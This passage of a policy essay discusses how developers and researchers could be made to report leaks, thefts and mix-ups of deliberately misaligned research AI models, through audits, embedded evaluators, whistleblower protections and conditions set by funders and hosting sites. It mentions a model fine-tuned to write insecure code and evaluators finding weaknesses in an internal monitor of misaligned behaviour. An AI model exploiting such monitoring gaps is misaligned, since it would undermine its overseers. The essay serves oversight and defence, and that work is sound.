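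Auditors could compare the logs with the register and the company's reports. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require the largest developers to have two outside audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. Audits six months apart would find a lost copy late, but they would still make it riskier for a company not to report the loss.

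Audits can also end up focusing on whatever is easy to check. Laboratory representatives complained to GAO that inspectors spent time checking that "Rob" in one record matched "Robert" in another. An auditor of research models should instead pick a few models and trace every copy, including those that outside testers received.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match the pledge with "employee-like access". The two companies have since offered different terms.

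Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"). They can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged legal communications and, generally, the design of its models. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

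OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a more serious restriction. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Even so, an employee could not quietly tell these assessors about an unreported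 theft, and receiving such reports would be one of their main roles in a reporting system.

Evaluators with good access find problems. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behavior and discovered new vulnerabilities. Evaluators have also published unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report does not adequately support its conclusion.

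Neither project was a search for unreported incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes assignments at OpenAI that cover training, monitoring and the behavior of models, but not tracing copies or checking for mislabeled files. Regulators who want evaluators to enforce a reporting duty would have to add these tasks and give the evaluators access to security records.

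Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the evaluators who examined the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and that one evaluator said the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident.

Money and contracts can also weaken evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is owned by Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for the work and with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports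 by evaluators it has not worked with before, saying that it needs time to build a working relationship with them. A law could set the terms of access and publication for everyone, which could remove the need to negotiate them.

Victims can reveal an incident that the developer has missed, as Hugging Face did, but some never notice a break-in, and those who do may not tell a regulator. A European Commission survey found that 81% of consumers with a product problem complained to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% to a government agency. The reporting period should therefore start when a developer receives an outside complaint that gives it good reason to suspect an incident.

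Employees are often the only people who know about a hidden incident, so protecting them from retaliation matters more than any other measure for thefts and mix-ups that leave no outside victim. California's SB 53 lets protected employees take concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who reported monthly updates on what they have done. But the law protects only staff whose jobs involve dealing with such risks, so an engineer who noticed a mislabeled model by chance might not qualify.

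A dispute at OpenAI shows another gap in SB 53, which does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely disclose a danger. In the fall of 2026 the company dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the matter is unresolved. If lawmakers want outside evaluators to find unreported incidents, they should add evaluators to the list.

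The federal Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it would protect reports of security weaknesses that could lead to the theft of AI technology. An employee would not have to wait for an injury before reporting. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

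The protection cannot help with incidents that no employee noticed. Some people will not risk their careers even with a right to sue, and a lawsuit may take years.

### University groups and independent researchers

Laws aimed at large developers leave out most university and nonprofit groups, which build many of the published misaligned research models. S. 5601 would not reach them either, because it applies only to companies with Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total. These groups depend on funders, journals and model-hosting sites, which could require them to report incidents with misaligned models. No major funder, journal or hosting site appears to do so already.

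Funders have the most leverage, as NIH's reporting rules for genetic engineering show. Without waiting for Congress, a government agency or charity that pays for alignment research could require a register of model copies, a written plan for each experiment and prompt notice of any leak. But a funder also has a stake in its grantees' reputations, so grantees should send their notices to the same recipient as companies do. Funders have no leverage over a student who makes a small model on a borrowed computer.

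Journals and conferences act later, often months after an incident. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, already asks authors to describe their safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Editors could also ask whether any copy of a model had left the authors' control. Many authors would answer honestly, though one who had hidden a leak would have a reason to lie. Journals are less needed to enforce reporting of surprising behavior, because researchers already want to publish it. The insecure-code finding, for example, reached other developers as a research result, without any duty to report.

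Hosting sites could help most with the models that researchers release by mistake. Hugging Face lets a model's owner require users to share their contact details before downloading. If it required this for any model that its maker labels as deliberately misaligned, a researcher who posted the wrong file could warn the people who downloaded it. The system would still miss copies on other sites, people who give false details, and makers who leave off the label.

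Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can also set conditions. Betley and his colleagues used such a service to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The weights of a model made this way stay with the company, which can keep the register and log who uses the model. It could also ask researchers for their written plan before training starts. This would not work for open models, which researchers download and change on their own computers. Some academics would also be reluctant to show unpublished plans to a company whose products they study.

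For a group of three people, the reporting form matters as much as the condition. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that details that are hard to judge at first, such as how many users an incident harmed, might be optional or wait for a later report. A small group's first notice could include only which model was involved, where copies may have gone and whom to call. Unregistered laboratories file most select agent release reports, so a duty can reach people outside the main regulated group if it requires little and they know about it.
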